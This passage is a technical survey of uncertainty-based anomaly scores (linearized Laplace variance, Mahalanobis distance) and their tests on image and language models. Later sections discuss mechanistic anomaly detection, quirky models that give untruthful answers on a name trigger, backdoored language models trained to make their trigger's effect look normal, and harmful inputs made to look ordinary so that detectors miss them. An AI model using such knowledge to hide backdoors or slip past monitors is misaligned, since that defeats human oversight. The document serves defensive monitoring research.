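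$$v(x)=\frac1\delta\left[\lVert J(x)\rVert^2-\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta}\,\bigl(J(x)\,u_i\bigr)^2\right]$$

The first term is the variance before any training data. For each direction that the training data constrain, the formula subtracts the contribution of the Jacobian's component along that direction, almost entirely if λᵢ is much larger than the prior precision δ. The variance is therefore large when the Jacobian has a large norm and points mostly in directions that the training data barely constrain.

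For the two-weight network trained only on the example at x = 1, with a prior precision of 1 and negligible noise, the score is v(x) = (x − 1)²/2. It is 0 at the training input, 2 at x = 3 and 40.5 at x = 10.

The score is at most ‖J(x)‖²/δ. So if the output barely depends on the weights at an unusual input, the score is low regardless of the Jacobian's direction.

Computing the score for a large network requires storing the directions uᵢ. For a model with a billion weights, a hundred directions would take up 400 gigabytes. Sketching methods reduce this with random projections, which compress long vectors while roughly preserving their inner products. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) describes SCOD, which uses a sketch to find the most important directions in one pass over the data but still stores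 them at full length. The method in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) stores only compressed versions. If each compressed direction has a million numbers, the hundred directions would take up 0.4 gigabytes, and the projection itself would take up about 4 gigabytes more.

### A cheaper baseline

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features h are from the average training features m, in units that account for how much the features usually vary. If S is the covariance matrix of the training features, the squared distance is

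$$d^2=(h-m)^\top S^{-1}(h-m)$$

This is closely related to the last-layer variance. Suppose the last layer has a bias, so that z consists of h and a constant 1. If all N training examples have the same curvature weight w and the prior is negligible, then

$$z^\top H^{-1}z=\frac{1+d^2}{wN}$$

The two scores rank every input in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and flag the same anomalies at any false-alarm rate. The same algebra applies to the two-weight network with both training examples, where the Jacobian (−x, 1) takes the place of z. The formula gives (1 + x²)/20, or (1 + x²)/21 when we include the prior.

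The scores differ when these conditions fail. In a classifier, the weights p(1−p) are small for training examples that the model classifies confidently, so those examples have little effect on which inputs count as familiar. The usual Mahalanobis score for classifiers also differs in that it measures the distance to the nearest class average. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives this formula and a variant that first scales every feature vector to length 1, so that length doesn't affect the score.

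The difference matters most for reward models, where H comes from differences between responses. In the earlier example, each of the 100 comparisons was between a response with features (1, 0.3) and one with features (1, −0.3). A new response with features (1, 0.3) has a variance of 1.00 under H, although the training data contain 100 just like it. A response with features (0.5, 0.9), unlike anything in the data, has a variance of 0.27. The matrix of individual responses gives variances of 0.010 and 0.044, which correctly ranks the second response as more unusual. A developer who uses H to bound rewards therefore needs a separate score to flag unusual responses.

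Mahalanobis distance takes as little computation per query as a last-layer method and needs no curvature or prior precision. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies it to a guardrail, a model that classifies requests to a language model as safe or unsafe. The method averages a request's token features from the second-to-last layer, measures the distance from that average to the average safe request and the average unsafe one, and flags the request if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. Any linearized method that uses all the layers should have to beat a baseline like this.

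### What the theorem about distant inputs guarantees

A network built from linear layers and ReLUs divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number c, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, and the logit usually grows in proportion to c. The network's confidence then approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data.

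Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian posterior prevents this in two-class networks. The standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to c, so the ratio in the probit formula levels off. If only the last layer is uncertain, with mean weights μ and covariance Σ, then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{confidence}(cx)\;\le\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

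where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. They proved a similar bound for a posterior over all the weights.

The bound is below 100% but can be very close to it. If μ has length 1, the bound is 83% when λ_min is 1 and 99.99999% when λ_min is 0.01. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that distant inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones, which a detector needs.

In the experiments, a last-layer Laplace approximation detected scaled-up random noise well with two classes but poorly with ten, a case the theorem doesn't cover. For a network that distinguishes two kinds of handwritten digit, the AUROC for detecting noise scaled up 100 times was 0.002 with plain confidence and 0.996 with the last-layer method. With all ten digits and noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method had an AUROC of 0.096 and an average confidence of 99.9% on the noise, while a Kronecker-factored posterior over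 all the layers had an AUROC of 0.973. The gains on real photographs were small. When a CIFAR-10 classifier had to detect pictures of house numbers, the last-layer method raised AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964.

The theorem is of little use for text because a prompt cannot be multiplied by 2,000. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and has a fixed vector, so a Welsh poem is no further from the origin than an English essay. The poem is unusual because of its combination of tokens.

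Most language models also contain layer normalization or something similar, which rescales the activations at each layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer in an infinitely wide network bounds the variance given by the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The network's outputs remain bounded too, which removes the problem that Kristiadi and colleagues set out to solve. But because the variance is bounded, a developer can't count on the error bar to keep widening as inputs become stranger.

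### Tests on images and other small tasks

Sharma and colleagues trained networks or used existing ones for six tasks, and measured how well SCOD separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The "later layers" version uses only the last few layers, or the last 15% of layers in the larger networks. The plain score is the entropy of the network's prediction, which doesn't exist for the three regression tasks. The figures are AUROCs.

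| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | SCOD | SCOD, later layers | Deep ensemble | Plain entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines | White wines | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.870 | – |
| Rotated 2s | Other angles and digits | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.788 | – |
| Runway in clear morning light | Other times and weather | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Digits 0 and 1 | Other digits, clothing | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
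| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9, clothing | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | Photographs from Tiny ImageNet | 0.908 | 0.932 | – | 0.922 |

SCOD was most useful for regression, where the network's output includes no uncertainty estimate. On the classifiers, plain entropy did nearly as well. In the CIFAR-10 test, which used a network with 7 million weights, SCOD applied to later layers took five times as long per image as plain entropy. Its AUROC was 0.01 higher, but it did slightly worse on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when anomalies are rare.

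SCOD measures how much the predicted probabilities would change, so it multiplies the variance of a two-class logit by p(1−p). Because this factor is small when the model is confident, SCOD's score can be very low even for an unusual input, like the gradient score for generated answers. The variance of the logit itself is a better way to find unusual inputs.

Miani and colleagues tested their score on image networks with 15,000 to 200 million weights, allowing every method memory for about three copies of the network. These are some of the AUROCs:

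| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Sketched Lanczos | Laplace, low-rank | Laplace, diagonal | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Celebrity faces | Food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
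| ImageNet | Eight held-out classes (average) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | – |

Sketching usually beat the low-rank Laplace approximation because it could keep more directions in the same memory, but the results varied widely. The network trained on digits usually had lower variance on clothing than on digits (AUROC 0.26), and swapping the two datasets raised the AUROC to 0.94. On ImageNet, the largest test, AUROC ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes, with only one trained network. The comparison leaves out plain confidence and Mahalanobis distance, either of which might have done better.

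### Tests on language models

The most direct test on a language model is in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026), which applies linearized Laplace-LoRA to RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million weights. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81 for detecting news articles with a model trained to classify sentiment, and 0.83 to 0.90 for detecting film reviews with a model trained on news articles. These are easy cases because news articles and film reviews are obviously different. The comparison also leaves out the plain fine-tuned model, so we can't tell how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

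Their main contribution is a way to choose the prior precision before fine-tuning, which matters here because the prior largely determines the variance of an unfamiliar input. They compare the pretrained model's errors rₙ and rₘ on pairs of training examples. If fine-tuning needs to change the weights a lot, examples with similar gradients g should have similar errors:

$$\text{average of } r_nr_m\approx\theta\,g_n^\top g_m$$

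θ is the prior variance of each entry in the weight update, and least squares over all the pairs gives an estimate of it. The method needs no validation data but, like marginal likelihood, it applies a scale learned from familiar examples to directions they don't test.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) trained other kinds of Bayesian adapter to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then tested whether their uncertainty could identify text from two other datasets. For the best method, aleatoric uncertainty separated the datasets more clearly than epistemic uncertainty did. A version of the same adapter without a posterior over the weights also did well, so detection didn't depend on having one.

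Samplawski and colleagues did not measure how well Laplace-LoRA detected the noisy images in their image-noise test. No one seems to have published a test of linearized variance as an anomaly score on a language model with billions of weights. Published results for models of any size also seem to omit the share of anomalies this score catches at a very low false-alarm rate.

### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

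In alignment, the most worrying anomalies may produce outputs that look normal. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The pictures are the same in both cases. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has learned when its output may be misleading.)

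Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag the second case. A developer collects trusted examples in which nobody tampered with the cameras, works out how the model normally arrives at its prediction, and checks whether the same explanation holds for a new input. Unlike ordinary novelty detection, which looks at how strange the input is, this method examines the process inside the model.

ARC's research on this is mainly theoretical. Mark Xu of ARC discussed with Filan (2023) how a formal theory of heuristic arguments might define such an anomaly mathematically. The main tests of simple distance scores come from EleutherAI, another non-profit research group.

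Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned "quirky" language models that made systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. However, a detector could do this by detecting the change of name rather than any difference in how the model reached its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the truthful character's names, then tested them on hard questions with names not used in the fitting. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

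The overall averages don't show how much the results varied by task. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five. On three of those five, Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two characters, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the remaining two, city populations and sentiment, but the detectors were still close to chance.

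Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that use gradients to estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer. With Mahalanobis distance, these scored 0.827 on Mistral and 0.639 on Llama, so they did not consistently improve on the activations alone. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data did better, with one reaching 0.936 on Mistral. However, they need a batch of anomalies to work from, so they don't suit a developer who has to catch the first one.

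Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method closer to the Laplace approximation. They draw many small changes to the weights and record how the model's loss changes on a new input and on trusted examples. If the model processes them in the same way, the losses should rise and fall together. Under a Laplace approximation, the covariance between the two losses is approximately

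$$\nabla\ell(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla\ell(x')$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and Σ is the posterior covariance computed from trusted data. They tested the method on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, including in models trained to make the trigger's effect on the activations look normal.

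Lyons Keenan and colleagues also observed that the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more when the weights change, which supports using variance as a score. They reason that a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should rely on weight directions that trusted examples don't constrain, which are the directions where Σ assigns the most variance. This argument holds only if Σ comes from trusted data alone. If the curvature included the examples that taught the model the backdoor, those directions would be constrained too and the variance could be small.

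This is good evidence for the underlying idea but not for linearized error bars, because the method samples weights and bases its scores on correlations instead of variances. Planted backdoors may also be easier to detect than problems that arise naturally. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that models had learned during pretraining and found signs that these work through the models' normal circuits, so there may be no unusual activations to find.

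### Ten anomalies in a million inputs

The earlier false-alarm example assumed 100 anomalies in a million daily requests. If there are only ten, a detector that catches 95% of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate will flag nine or ten real anomalies a day along with about 10,000 normal requests, so roughly one flag in a thousand is real. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them would take more than 830 hours a day.

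The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half the flags to be real. To show that a detector achieves this rate, a developer would need to run it on about 300,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm.

Few of the detectors above come close even to a 95% catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, we can work out the catch rate from AUROC:

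| AUROC | Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms | Anomalies caught at 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.741 (Mahalanobis, Llama 3.1 8B) | 8% | 0.04% |
| 0.816 (Mahalanobis, Mistral 7B) | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 (best Laplace-LoRA result, RoBERTa-large) | 30% | 0.7% |
| 0.98 (backdoors, functional attribution) | 72% | 9% |
| 0.9975 | 95% | 38% |

Real scores aren't exactly normally distributed, and a detector could do better than this if some anomalies had scores far from all the others, but AUROC can't show whether any do.

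A weak detector can still be useful as a first filter. If a second detector also caught 95% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, only about 100 false alarms and nine real anomalies would remain. But independence is hard to achieve. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. A detector based on activations and one based on gradients had a correlation of only 0.60, which suggests the second filter should use a different kind of signal from the first.

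### When novelty and harm come apart

Last-layer methods and Mahalanobis distance can't flag an unusual input whose features look ordinary. Averaging over tokens makes such misses more likely. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a feature is 1 for the first token of a text and −1 for the second, so its average is zero, the same as for a text where both are zero. Using Jacobians from all the layers might separate the two texts, but the poor results on image networks show this isn't guaranteed.

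**Harmful inputs are not always unusual.** A request for a phishing email can look much like a request for an ordinary business email. If the training data contain thousands of phishing requests, another one will be familiar, and adding more to the data will lower its unusualness score further. *AdaptiveGuard* would not flag a request close to its average unsafe example as unusual, so the guardrail's classifier has to catch it. People who know that a detector is in use may also find ways to make harmful inputs look ordinary.

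Unusual inputs can be harmless, such as the first message a user writes in Welsh or the first question about a product launched yesterday. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that using either uncertainty or feature distance to decide whether an input comes from a new distribution is fundamentally flawed, because a familiar input can be ambiguous and a new one can be easy. They find that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove the problem.

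The objection is weaker if a developer wants to know where the training data do not determine the output, since linearized variance is meant to measure this. It applies fully if the developer wants to find dangerous inputs. Reviewers can add harmless flagged inputs to the trusted data so that similar ones score lower in future, but harmful inputs that resemble them will then score lower too.
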